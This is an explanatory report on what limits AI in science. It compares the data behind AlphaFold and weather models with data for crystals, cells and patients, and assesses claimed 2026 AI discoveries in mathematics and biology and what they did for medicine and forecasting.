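The $21 billion appears to come from the archive's own managers. It is the replacement cost given by Berman and Burley, in *Protein Data Bank (PDB)*, a 2025 review, for the 214,070 structures that the archive held in 2023. It matches an assumed average of $100,000 per structure:

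214,070 × $100,000 ≈ $21.4 billion

At that average price, 170,000 structures would cost $17 billion. The average is very rough. RCSB PDB (2016), the American group that helps to run the archive, estimated that replacing one structure would cost from $50,000 to more than $250,000, which would put the 2023 total between $11 billion and more than $53 billion.

The 53 years are also a poor guide to how long another field would need. The archive opened in 1971 and had 10,000 structures by 1999, but it reached 100,000 in 2014 and more than 230,000 by early 2025. Better X-ray sources and robots had cut the work on some smaller proteins from years to weeks or days. AlphaFold 2's training data ended in April 2018, so it used none of the structures added in the last few years of that period.

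These billions paid for biologists to measure structures for their own research, not to train an AI system, and the archive collected the results at very little extra cost. Berman and Burley estimate that checking and storing a new structure cost about $420 in 2023, plus about $10 a year to preserve it. Depositing structures was voluntary at first, and valuable data were at risk of being lost. Crystallographers published guidelines in 1989, and most journals later refused to publish a structure unless it had been deposited. From 2008, depositors using crystallography also had to supply the underlying X-ray data. Griffin and colleagues credit the journals' rule and the archive's professional curators for the high quality of AlphaFold's training data.

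Weather forecasting has a similar history. Governments paid for balloons, ships and satellites because they wanted forecasts, and the ERA5 reanalysis later turned the observations into a consistent record. ECMWF, the European centre that produces ERA5, reports that it uses about 750,000 observations a day for 1979 and about 24 million a day for the end of 2018. The record gives the state of the atmosphere at 137 heights for every hour since January 1940, and the centre extends it daily (Hersbach, 2023, *ERA5 atmospheric reanalysis*).

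Both fields therefore had decades of measurements that others had already paid for, and rules or institutions that kept those measurements consistent, a combination few other fields have.

### Five problems compared

| Problem | Clear measure of success | Data | Simulator | Blind test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather over the next ten days | Yes: error against what happened | Hourly since 1940, much richer since satellites | Good | Every new day |
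| Protein structure | Yes: distance from the measured atoms | About 170,000 structures, plus billions of related sequences | Too slow for most proteins | CASP, since 1994 |
| Stable crystals | Yes for stability, no for usefulness | Tens of thousands of known crystals, plus calculated ones | Good for perfect crystals near absolute zero | None as established as CASP; chemists can try to make the crystal |
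| A cell's response to a drug | Partly: gene activity is measurable, but which changes matter is unclear | 100 million cells in one 2025 dataset, but few drugs and cell types | None accurate enough | A contest began in 2025, for genes only |
| Whether a drug works in patients | Yes within a trial, but it differs between diseases | Few drugs, and often private results | None | Each new trial, after years |

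Weather and protein structure meet all the conditions. The other three problems meet fewer of them, for different reasons.

### Crystals: calculation in place of experiment

Materials scientists can calculate a crystal's energy from quantum mechanics, so they can generate training data without making the crystal. Amil Merchant, Simon Batzner and colleagues at Google DeepMind used such calculations to build GNoME, which they described in Nature in 2023. They trained a neural network on about 69,000 crystals from the Materials Project, a public database, and used it to pick promising candidates from a huge number of possible crystals. They then calculated the candidates' energies with conventional software, added the results to the training data and repeated the process.

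Their measure of stability compares a crystal with everything it could turn into:

ΔE = E(crystal) − E(best mixture of other compounds with the same atoms)

If a new crystal has an energy of −1.50 electronvolts per atom and the best competing mixture has −1.46, ΔE is −0.04 and the crystal should not break down. GNoME predicted 2.2 million new crystals that passed this test against previously known compounds. About 380,000 remained stable when the comparison also included the other new crystals. Merchant and colleagues reported that other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures.

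Cheetham and Seshadri, two chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, found "scant evidence" of predictions that were novel, credible and useful in Google DeepMind's list (*Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, 2024). 404 Media reports that they examined a random sample of the 380,000 predictions and that none met all three criteria, though they expected the full list to contain some strikingly novel compounds. According to Silicon Republic, Google DeepMind told The Register that it stood by all the claims in its paper.

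Their most specific objection, which The Stack quotes, is that many of the entries arrange metal atoms in a neat order that is unlikely in reality. A short calculation shows why this matters. If two metals can swap places freely in equal numbers, the disorder lowers the crystal's free energy by

kT ln 2

for each place, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 1,000 kelvin, a plausible temperature for making an oxide, this comes to 0.06 electronvolts. If the neat arrangement saves less energy than that, the metals will mix, and the "new" crystal may be only a tidy version of a known disordered one. GNoME's calculations ignore this effect because they apply to perfect crystals near absolute zero.

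The objection about usefulness is less fair as a criticism of GNoME, because its developers trained it to predict stability. But the objection does show a limit on what a simulator can replace, because calculation can supply almost unlimited data about whether a perfect crystal is stable but far less about whether anyone can make it or would want to.

### Cells and patients

Biologists have no equivalent calculation for a living cell. Several groups want to build a "virtual cell", a model that predicts how a cell will respond to a drug or a genetic change. Hassabis says in Hassabis and Manyika that he has wanted one for more than twenty years, because researchers could explore ideas on a computer and use the laboratory only to check the results. He expects to build it in stages, perhaps modelling a single chain of reactions first and then a yeast cell. Researchers can't use a simulator to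 generate the training data for this problem, because the simulator is what they are trying to build.

The data have to come from experiments, which have grown quickly. In February 2025 the start-up Vevo Therapeutics (now Tahoe Therapeutics) released Tahoe-100M, a record of gene activity in 100 million cells. It covers 50 cancer cell lines and about 1,100 treatments, each a drug at a particular dose. That makes 55,000 combinations, with about 1,800 cells for each. A model that has to predict the effect of an unfamiliar drug learns more from a new treatment than from another cell given an old one, so 55,000 is a better measure of the dataset's size than 100 million. Even 55,000 is an upper limit, because the same drug often has similar effects at different doses.

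The field has begun to build a blind test as well. In 2025 the Arc Institute started an annual Virtual Cell Challenge with a top prize of $100,000. For the first round it measured the effects of turning down 300 genes in human stem cells and kept some of the results secret. Judging the entries is harder than in CASP, because a cell has thousands of active genes and biologists don't agree on how to combine the prediction errors for them into one score. More data may not be enough either, since the large cell models in the test by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues did no better than simple addition.

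Data about patients are scarcer still. Berman and Burley count 171 small-molecule drugs that American regulators approved from 2010 to 2018, or 19 a year. The many more drugs that failed are also informative, but companies often keep the details private. Each trial also takes years and studies a different disease in different people. Nobody could train a network like AlphaFold on a few hundred successes with so little in common. A specialised model can still help with an earlier step, for which data exist. The archive held structures for about 88 per cent of the proteins that those 171 drugs act on.

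### Decades or years

Schmidt and Mahesh's forecast depends on two obstacles. The first is institutional, because large datasets are hard to fund and coordinate, and companies own some of the best ones. The second is that results vary from one laboratory to another.

Nina Miolane, who studies machine learning for biological images, writes in an essay republished by Long Now that a leading database of medical images has 59,000 images and that one of the largest public collections of 3D images of human stem cells has about 32,000. She thinks AI needs about a thousand times as many, which would be tens of millions. That can't be a general rule, because AlphaFold's developers succeeded with far fewer examples. Hassabis says that about 150,000 protein structures were "just about enough". The developers made up for some of the shortage by building geometry into the model and using the sequences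 of related proteins. Miolane also describes new kinds of network that need much less data.

More optimistic people think somebody can simply commission the missing data. OpenBind, a British consortium, began in June 2025 with up to £8 million from the government. It aims to produce about 500,000 structures of proteins with drug-like molecules attached over five years, more than twice as many structures as the whole Protein Data Bank held at the start of 2025. If £8 million paid for all of them, each would cost £16. The real cost will be higher, since the consortium uses an existing X-ray facility and may need more money, but even £1,600 would be a small fraction of $100,000. Part of the difference is that attaching a new molecule to a protein that already forms good crystals is much easier than working out the structure of an unfamiliar protein.

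Companies are paying for larger cell datasets. Tahoe Therapeutics raised $30 million in August 2025, partly to measure a billion cells. In January 2026 Illumina, which makes sequencing machines, announced a billion-cell atlas with the drug companies AstraZeneca, Merck and Eli Lilly, covering the effects of genetic changes in more than 200 cell lines. Collecting the data in one organisation with one method can avoid much of the inconsistency between laboratories. Tahoe also grows cells from many lines together in the same dish, so they all share the same conditions. A model trained on such data may still fail to predict how cells behave in a body, because it has learned only from cells in a dish.

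Automated laboratories could lower the cost further, but they save less if a chemist still has to check what they have made. The best-known example, A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, uses AI to choose materials and recipes, and a robot arm to mix and heat the ingredients. Its developers reported 41 new compounds in 17 days, but other chemists objected that people had already made some of them, as Helix (2026) recounts.

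Some useful data exist but nobody can use them. Griffin and colleagues mention decades of unreleased results from publicly funded fusion experiments, and laboratory measurements that researchers throw away for lack of stable funding. A simulator can help when data are scarce. Google DeepMind's researchers had little experimental data on controlling the hot gas in a fusion reactor, so they trained their system on a fast new simulator from the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne.

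The forecast of decades therefore looks too pessimistic for measurements that one laboratory can standardise and repeat, such as how molecules bind to proteins or how cell lines react to drugs. Laboratories are producing these datasets within years and for millions of dollars, not billions, although no model trained on them has yet matched AlphaFold's success. The forecast is much more convincing for data on the course of a disease in people, because more money cannot shorten a ten-year follow-up.

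### What a general model can do without the data

Schmidt and Mahesh's alternative is an agent that reasons from whatever evidence there is. In mathematics and computer science this can avoid the shortage of data entirely, because breakthroughs there "can rest on reasoning alone", according to a Google DeepMind essay on AI agents. In biology and chemistry a general model starts with what people have already measured and written down. Latent Space's *The Scientist and the Simulator* argues that curing cancer and designing materials will take AI that can predict the physical world as well as reason about text.

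Prior knowledge can still greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose one of 1,000 compounds kills a certain bacterium. A chemist testing them in random order would need about 500 tests on average. If a language model uses the literature to pick 50 compounds, and the right one is among them, the average falls to about 25. The chemist still has to do those tests, and if the literature is misleading, the right compound may not be among the 50.

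A specialised model might need thousands of measurements to make any useful prediction about these compounds, but it could then score millions more with very little extra work. The general model is therefore better suited to a question that a laboratory will ask once, unless many other laboratories will ask it repeatedly, in which case a specialised model is better. Protein structure prediction is an extreme case of a repeated question, which is one reason a single model for it was worth so much effort.

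General models can also help to build the datasets. Griffin and colleagues describe a team that used Gemini to find and extract specific data from the most relevant of 200,000 papers within a day. A specialised model could then learn from measurements that would otherwise remain scattered through the text of papers. But the papers come from many laboratories with different methods, so a dataset made this way has the inconsistency that worries Schmidt and Mahesh. It also has too few examples of what doesn't work, because scientists publish their failures less often than their successes.

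## What general models have contributed to research so far

Schmidt and Mahesh expect general models to make discoveries in fields that lack the data for a specialised model. AI companies announced a series of discoveries in 2026, mostly in mathematics, but the announcements don't always make clear how much people contributed. Assessing each discovery requires knowing what the general model did, which specialised tools it used, what people did, and who checked the result.

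### The unit distance conjecture

The disproof of Erdős's conjecture in May 2026 is the simplest case, because people only chose the problems and checked the proof. OpenAI gave a general reasoning model a collection of Erdős's problems to see whether it could do research, and the model produced a proof that this conjecture is false. The company says it built no extra software to steer the model through possible proof strategies.

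For n points, Erdős had found arrangements with about

n<sup>1 + C/log log n</sup>

pairs exactly one unit apart, where C is a constant. The exponent sinks towards 1 as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. The model's arrangements have at least n<sup>1+δ</sup> pairs for infinitely many values of n, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The model's proof gave no value for δ, but Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, has shown that it can be 0.014. That is small, but it doesn't shrink, so it overtakes the older exponent once n is large enough. Mathematicians still don't know the best possible exponent, only that it is no higher than 4/3.

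The result has stood since May. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) reports that the mathematician Daniel Litt called it the first result an AI has produced autonomously that he finds exciting in itself.

### Navier–Stokes and the October manuscripts

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. Mathematicians want to know whether a smooth flow can break down, for example by reaching an infinite speed. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each one.

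On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved a case of the problem. The model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and formalising and verifying it took another 17 hours, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. The company reportedly used 10,000 agents and spent millions of dollars.

According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), formalising meant rewriting the whole result in Lean, the proof-checking language that AlphaProof uses. Lean is a specialised tool, but it isn't an AI model and doesn't come up with proofs. A person also has to check that the statement at the top of the file is the one mathematicians care about, because Lean can't check this.

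How much people contributed to this result is disputed. Hours before the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted progress that he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had made on the problem. They were building on a programme that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. Buckmaster says OpenAI's model used the same approach that he and Alpöge had been pursuing with the help of Claude and OpenAI's Codex, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Some people allege that OpenAI used unpublished research that mathematicians had shared with its tools, which the company strongly denies. It does say that it took up the problem after hearing that rivals were close to a solution, which even without a leak was useful information for deciding where to spend millions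 of dollars.

In late November, ETV Bharat reported that many people found OpenAI's result credible but that it had no formal recognition. By then, Alpöge and Buckmaster had released a 79-page paper with what they say is a stronger result, that a calm fluid can reach infinite speed with no outside force. Their proof depends on a numerical certificate they had not yet released, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

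On 6 October OpenAI published a much larger set of results from the same model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems and released 722 manuscripts on 372 of them, about one in eleven, including only results it considered significant. An average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which addresses a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately.

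A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. One contained a sign error that invalidated its main argument, and the other two relied on it. OpenAI also revised 14 more. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He told New Scientist that only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a formal check in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

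By the end of November, about 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some errors, possibly serious ones, and is most concerned about the proofs that have not been checked in Lean. An independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the results. For now, only the results with Lean proofs deserve a good deal of confidence.

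Several mathematicians suspect that the model also posed some of the problems, because the questions are so specific or run against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model did some of what Hassabis considers the hardest part of science, though Buzzard's count suggests that not all of its questions would have interested a specialist.

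### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and an unreleased version of Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis states that every zero of the zeta function is either a negative even integer or a complex number with real part ½. These zeros are closely connected with the prime numbers.

One consequence is a limit on how irregular the primes can be. If π(x) is the number of primes up to x, and li(x) is a refined form of an estimate by Carl Friedrich Gauss, the hypothesis implies that

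|π(x) − li(x)| < √x ln x / 8π

for every x above 2,657. (The π on the right is the usual 3.14.) There are 78,498 primes below a million and the estimate is about 78,627, so the error is 129, well within the limit of about 550. Computers had confirmed the pattern for a great many numbers, but a proof has to cover all of them.

Alpöge chose the approach. Mathematicians had already proved a version of the Riemann hypothesis for objects called function fields, and one of the proofs, by Sergei Stepanov, uses functions that equal zero many times at the same point. Mathematicians count these repeated zeros by differentiating the function, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of differentiation. Alpöge combined two ideas in a simplified setting and found the corresponding situation in the real problem. Those ideas led him and Claude to try imitating the repeated zeros with a chain of operations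 called theta lifts, and Claude suggested the chain's length. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi quotes Alpöge as saying that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. The timeline in Alpöge's letter begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October, the day it released its manuscripts, so Claude and Alpöge may have had help from another company's model.

The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to read. A day later, the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops the language, and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintains its library of mathematics, certified that the proof is correct. Volunteers had confirmed that the code proves the hypothesis as the library states it and assumes nothing extra. They also ran it through several independent checkers, written in different programming languages so that a bug in one was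 unlikely to appear in another. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect argument, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

*An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (Techno-Science, 2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that another team says it has compressed the proof to about 76,000 lines. The joint certificate covers the original hypothesis but not the generalised version that Alpöge also claims.

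The proof also indirectly settles one of OpenAI's October claims, that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. The full Riemann hypothesis implies this, so the claim is true even if the argument in OpenAI's manuscript is wrong.

Mathematicians therefore have very good evidence that the hypothesis is true but understand very little about why. Alpöge admits that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it "completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author doesn't fully understand, according to a news report quoted in the Off the Kuff blog post *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) reports that the Clay Institute had not decided by early December whether to award its prize. The institute's rules require publication, a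 wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

On the same day, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released a draft proof of more than 900 pages. He had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI, and he says it isn't ready for publication. Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, thinks it is credible and has no major gaps. If it holds up, AI wasn't needed to prove the hypothesis, but AI made a proof available sooner. The difference between 12 years and Alpöge's six weeks overstates how much time AI saved, because Alpöge is an expert in number theory and started from recent results.

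The speed still surprised almost everyone. About five weeks before the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao had said the problem needed something beyond current AI and suggested 2050 as a possible date.

### Biology, where someone has to do the experiment

No program can check a biological hypothesis the way Lean checks a proof. The best-known result from Co-Scientist, Google's group of Gemini agents, could still be checked because a laboratory had already done the experiments. Google published its paper on the system in Nature in May 2026, but the test dates from early 2025.

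José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years studying pieces of DNA that move between bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance, and they wanted to know how the same pieces get into many different species. Each piece carries the instructions for its own protein shell but not for a tail, the part a virus uses to attach to a bacterium. The group found that the shells pick up tails from viruses that infect different species. Before publishing this, they asked Co-Scientist to explain how the DNA spreads so widely. Within two days it returned five ranked hypotheses, and the first was the mechanism they had found.

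Co-Scientist had the group's 2023 paper, which reported that these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses. It still had to infer that the tails could come from viruses of many different bacteria, and that this would explain the spread. Penadés told New Scientist that everything had already been published in separate pieces, and that the system put them together. That is useful, and biologists had not done it from the papers alone. But it is much less than repeating years of laboratory work in two days, because those years also produced the 2023 paper, the question and the evidence that the answer is right.

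Robin, a system from the non-profit FutureHouse, took part in a whole cycle of hypothesis and experiment on dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Its agents read the literature and suggested helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris. They then listed drugs that might do this, and people tested some of them on cells in a dish. Robin analysed the measurements, suggested a further experiment to find out how the best drug worked, and proposed a second list of drugs. One of these, ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma, also helped the cells to clear debris.

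Robin used literature searches and ordinary statistical code, and no specialised model comparable to AlphaFold. People did all the laboratory work. FutureHouse describes ripasudil as a new candidate for this disease, though biologists had already studied related drugs for other eye conditions. The evidence comes from FutureHouse's own experiments on cells, so nobody yet knows whether the drug would help patients.

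OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company with a robotic laboratory, used the language model GPT-5 to design mixtures for cell-free protein synthesis, in which the contents of broken-up cells make a protein. Robots prepared the mixtures and measured how much protein each one made, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round. People maintained the equipment, handled the reagents and improved the procedure. After testing more than 36,000 conditions, the companies estimated that the best mixture lowered the cost of the protein by 40 per cent.

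That estimate comes from two companies that sell the model and the laboratory work, and it concerns one test protein. The task also suits statistical optimisers, a much simpler method that laboratories already use. These programs fit a curve to past results and pick the most promising mixture to try next, and tens of thousands of measurements would have given them plenty of data. GPT-5's wider knowledge may have helped it choose which ingredients to include, and a comparison with an optimiser on the same budget would show how much that knowledge helped.

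The most disputed case in biology began on 23 September, when Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system, as Reuters reported. A group in Copenhagen then said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to the New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If the group's account is right, the case is poor evidence of what Claude could have discovered without those findings, though the enzyme system may be real and important whoever deserves the credit.

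### Tests that count the failures

Companies choose which discoveries to announce, so a list of successes can't show how often general models fail. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish both the problems its model solved and those it could not. Researchers can also measure how often models fail by setting the tasks themselves.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (2025), Song, Lu and colleagues asked experts to break real research projects into tasks, and wrote 1,125 questions about those tasks. The best models at the time got between 60 and 75 per cent right, depending on the scientific field. By comparison, GPT-5 got 86 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a well-known set of hard science questions not tied to particular research projects.

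The models' abilities vary widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. GPT-5 scored 85 per cent on planning how to make a molecule from simpler ones, but 23 per cent on working out a molecule's structure from its NMR spectrum, a standard laboratory measurement. Leading models from four companies also tended to fail at the same tasks. All four made the same mistake on four of 22 questions about making a type of porous crystal. Taking the majority answer from several models will therefore help a chemist less than one might hope.

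Song and colleagues also found that raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from medium to high increased its chemistry score from 53 to 60 per cent but barely changed its scores in the other three sciences. They took this as a sign of diminishing returns from more reasoning. Later progress in mathematics suggests that this may not apply to the models of late 2026, although leading models still misread spectra in newer tests by Han and colleagues.

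In the second part of the study, the models worked on whole projects, in which they proposed hypotheses, got results from simulations or experiments, and revised their ideas. No model was best at every project. Some did well on a project despite scoring poorly on the tasks within it, which Song and colleagues attribute partly to guided exploration and luck. This makes sense when something outside the model scores every attempt, because the model can make many bad guesses and keep the good one. Bad guesses would do more harm in a project with few chances to test ideas.

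Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on work closer to ordinary research. They gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers on AI, so the answers could not have been in the training data. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

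Two projects are too few to give a failure rate, and authors may judge other answers to their own research question harshly. Both companies have also released stronger models since. The study is still useful because AI research should suit an agent well, as the experiments run entirely on computers. Even so, doing the engineering was not enough to produce research that experts would accept.

### Which results needed a general model

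| Case | General model's part | Specialised tools | People's part | Checks by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture | Found the whole argument | None reported | Chose the problems | Nine mathematicians |
| Navier–Stokes (OpenAI) | Wrote the proof | Lean | Chose the problem; earlier work by others, with credit in dispute | Lean proof; no formal recognition |
| October manuscripts | Wrote the proofs, and perhaps posed some problems | Lean, for some | Selected what to publish | About 42 per cent of main results in Lean; three withdrawn |
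| Riemann hypothesis | Supplied key steps, including the length of the chain | Lean | Chose and directed the approach | Several independent checkers; prize undecided |
| Co-Scientist | Proposed a mechanism from published clues | None essential | Asked the question and did the experiments | The laboratory's own earlier results |
| Robin | Chose drugs and analysed results | Ordinary statistical code | Did the laboratory work | Cells in a dish |
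| OpenAI and Ginkgo | Designed the mixtures | Robotic laboratory | Maintained and improved the process | The two companies |
| Enzyme system | In dispute | Unclear | In dispute | Credit unresolved |

A specialised model could not have produced Co-Scientist's hypothesis or Robin's first list of drugs, if "specialised" means trained on one task, as AlphaFold was. Training such a model would require thousands of examples of scattered findings paired with the correct new hypothesis, and nobody has them. The model had to read papers on several subjects and see how they fitted together. Simpler software can do a little of this. In the 1980s the information scientist Don Swanson suggested fish oil for a circulation disorder by connecting two sets of papers that didn't cite each other. He later helped to build a program that looks for such links, but it only suggests pairs of topics, and a person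 has to work out whether there is a mechanism. A biologist could also have done the reading behind Co-Scientist's hypothesis and Robin's list, so a general model was necessary only in the sense that no other kind of AI could have done that part.

The Ginkgo result is at the other extreme, because an optimiser could probably have achieved much of it. The enzyme system can't be used as evidence for either side until it is clear what each contributor did.

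It is harder to tell whether the results in mathematics required a general model. A system trained only on mathematics might have found these proofs, since they needed no chemistry or history, and the specialised systems that did well on Olympiad problems can write difficult proofs. No purpose-built system has matched the general models' results on research problems, which is reasonable evidence that general training helps, but the gap could also be due to companies spending far more on general models.

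None of these cases shows a need for human-level ability across most intellectual tasks. GPT-5 designed Ginkgo's experiments, although it failed more than three-quarters of the NMR questions that Song and colleagues set. The Virtual Lab used the even older GPT-4o. The Riemann proof took ability far above a typical mathematician's, but in only one subject. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that such ability doesn't extend much beyond mathematics and programming.

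In most of the successful cases, people supplied something the models might have lacked, such as a good question, a promising approach or a laboratory. A model without that help might need a wider range of abilities. Kirgis's agents came closest to working without it, and the experts rejected what they produced.

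## From a good prediction to a cure or a warning

Mathematicians can use a proof as soon as someone has checked it, but a predicted storm track or protein structure helps people outside science only after others have acted on it. That takes days in weather forecasting and often more than a decade in medicine.

### From a forecast to a decision

WeatherNext's early forecast of Hurricane Melissa was only a first step. Once the US National Hurricane Center issued the official forecast, Jamaican authorities had to decide whom to warn and where to open shelters, and families had to decide whether to leave home.

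A simple rule describes decisions like these. Taking precautions is worthwhile if

p × L > C

where p is the probability that the storm hits, L is the loss the precautions would prevent and C is what they cost. Suppose that moving a hospital's patients costs $1 million and would prevent $5 million of harm in a direct hit. The hospital should move them whenever the probability is above 20 per cent. Forecasts of 50 and 80 per cent lead to the same decision, so a better forecast helps only if it takes the probability across the threshold, or does so sooner. If the move takes three days, a warning five days ahead is early enough and a warning two days ahead is too late.

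The verified record of the 2025 Atlantic season is good evidence that WeatherNext's forecasts were accurate, but it measures errors in track and wind speed, not how many people got to safety. Forecasters also had physics-based models, so WeatherNext's benefit is the difference between what people did and what they would have done without it. That difference is probably real but hard to measure.

The benefit of a hurricane forecast depends on a working warning system, radio stations, shelters and transport. A language model could translate a warning or answer callers' questions, but neither the forecast nor its benefit requires a general-purpose model.

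### What AlphaFold changed in biology

Biologists have had AlphaFold 2's predictions since July 2021, long enough for researchers to look for wider effects. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) looked for these effects in *AI in Science*, a study for the Innovation Growth Lab, a research group that studies innovation policy. They analysed about 5 million papers, patents, clinical articles and protein structures, tracing citations from three core AlphaFold papers. They compared work that built on AlphaFold with work that built on other leading advances of the period, some of which used AI, and with ordinary structural biology as a baseline.

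Researchers who built on AlphaFold submitted 45 to 49 per cent more experimentally measured structures than the baseline, and their proteins tended to be less like those already known. The effect on applied innovation was weaker, and *AI and science are colliding. How will they fuse?* (Richardson, 2026) calls it "moderate and mixed". Patents were 23 to 34 per cent more likely to cite work linked to AlphaFold, but the other advances had a similar effect. Clinical articles were about twice as likely to cite an AlphaFold-linked paper as a baseline one, yet the researchers and laboratories using AlphaFold saw no significant increase in clinical citations.

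Google DeepMind supported the study, although the Innovation Growth Lab says it kept control of the methods and conclusions. A more serious problem is that productive researchers may adopt new tools sooner, in which case some of the difference would exist even without AlphaFold.

A second study gives some reason to suspect this. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, found that the total number of experimental structures hardly changed after AlphaFold's release. If AlphaFold had made its many users 45 per cent more productive, the total should have risen noticeably, unless other biologists were producing fewer structures.

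AlphaFold did change how biologists do the experiments. In X-ray crystallography, they have to work out a protein's structure from the pattern the X-rays produce, which is easier if they can start from the known structure of a similar protein. Before AlphaFold, just under half of the X-ray structures with no known relative used this approach. The share then rose by 21 percentage points, because a predicted structure can also serve as the starting point. Biologists still run the experiment partly because AlphaFold usually predicts a protein's default shape, and they may need its shape with a drug attached.

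Hill and Stein also measured whether research moved towards proteins that AlphaFold had made easier to study. Of about 570,000 well-documented proteins, only 8 per cent had a measured structure before AlphaFold. For these "solved" proteins the prediction added little, so they serve as a comparison group for the unsolved ones. In simplified form, the effect is

(U<sub>after</sub> / U<sub>before</sub>) ÷ (S<sub>after</sub> / S<sub>before</sub>) − 1

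where U and S are the numbers of papers about unsolved and solved proteins, leaving out papers that report structures. If papers on solved proteins grew by 10 per cent and papers on unsolved ones by 32 per cent, the effect would be 1.32 / 1.10 − 1, or 20 per cent. The actual estimates were 16 to 25 per cent over the whole period after the release, and 35 to 40 per cent by 2024. These figures are relative, so they show that attention shifted towards neglected proteins but not that biologists did more research overall.

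Kellogg Insight's *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight?* (2026) describes scientists studying zebrafish reproduction who had identified an important protein but lacked the expertise to determine its structure. AlphaFold's prediction helped them plan further experiments on what the protein does, and they published the results in *Cell*, a leading journal.

Hill and Stein counted published tests of whether molecules act on a protein and found no similar increase in early drug research. The estimate is imprecise, the data end in 2024, and companies keep many of their tests private. Hill and Stein think a structure probably isn't enough by itself, because drug developers first need evidence that the protein matters in a disease, and gathering it takes years of work on cells and animals. A lack of possible targets is unlikely to explain the result, because a US government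 programme estimates that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 human proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15 per cent of them.

### AI-discovered drugs in trials

Other companies have used AI to design the drugs themselves. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), a consultancy's survey, cites a count of 117 treatments developed with AI that had entered human trials. Sixty had completed phase 1, which mainly tests safety in a small group, and eight had completed phase 2, which looks for signs that the treatment works. By the end of July 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration had approved none of them. The count includes drugs that AI designed from scratch and drugs for which it only sped up part of the work.

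The best-known candidate is rentosertib, for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used its own drug-discovery software to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design a molecule that blocks it. Singh (2026), in *AI in drug discovery*, says the company took 18 months to go from choosing the target to nominating a molecule for preclinical testing, compared with three to four years by traditional methods.

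*A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes the phase 2a trial, in which researchers in China randomly assigned 71 adults to take a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks alongside their usual medicines. The main purpose was to test safety. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that the amount of air patients could breathe out after a full breath rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the group taking 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 ml in the placebo group. The difference of 118.7 ml is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 people, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that progresses over years.

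Insilico registered a phase 3 trial in July 2026, with about 320 patients taking the drug or a comparison treatment for 52 weeks. An antibody for severe asthma that Generate:Biomedicines engineered with AI had entered phase 3 in December 2025.

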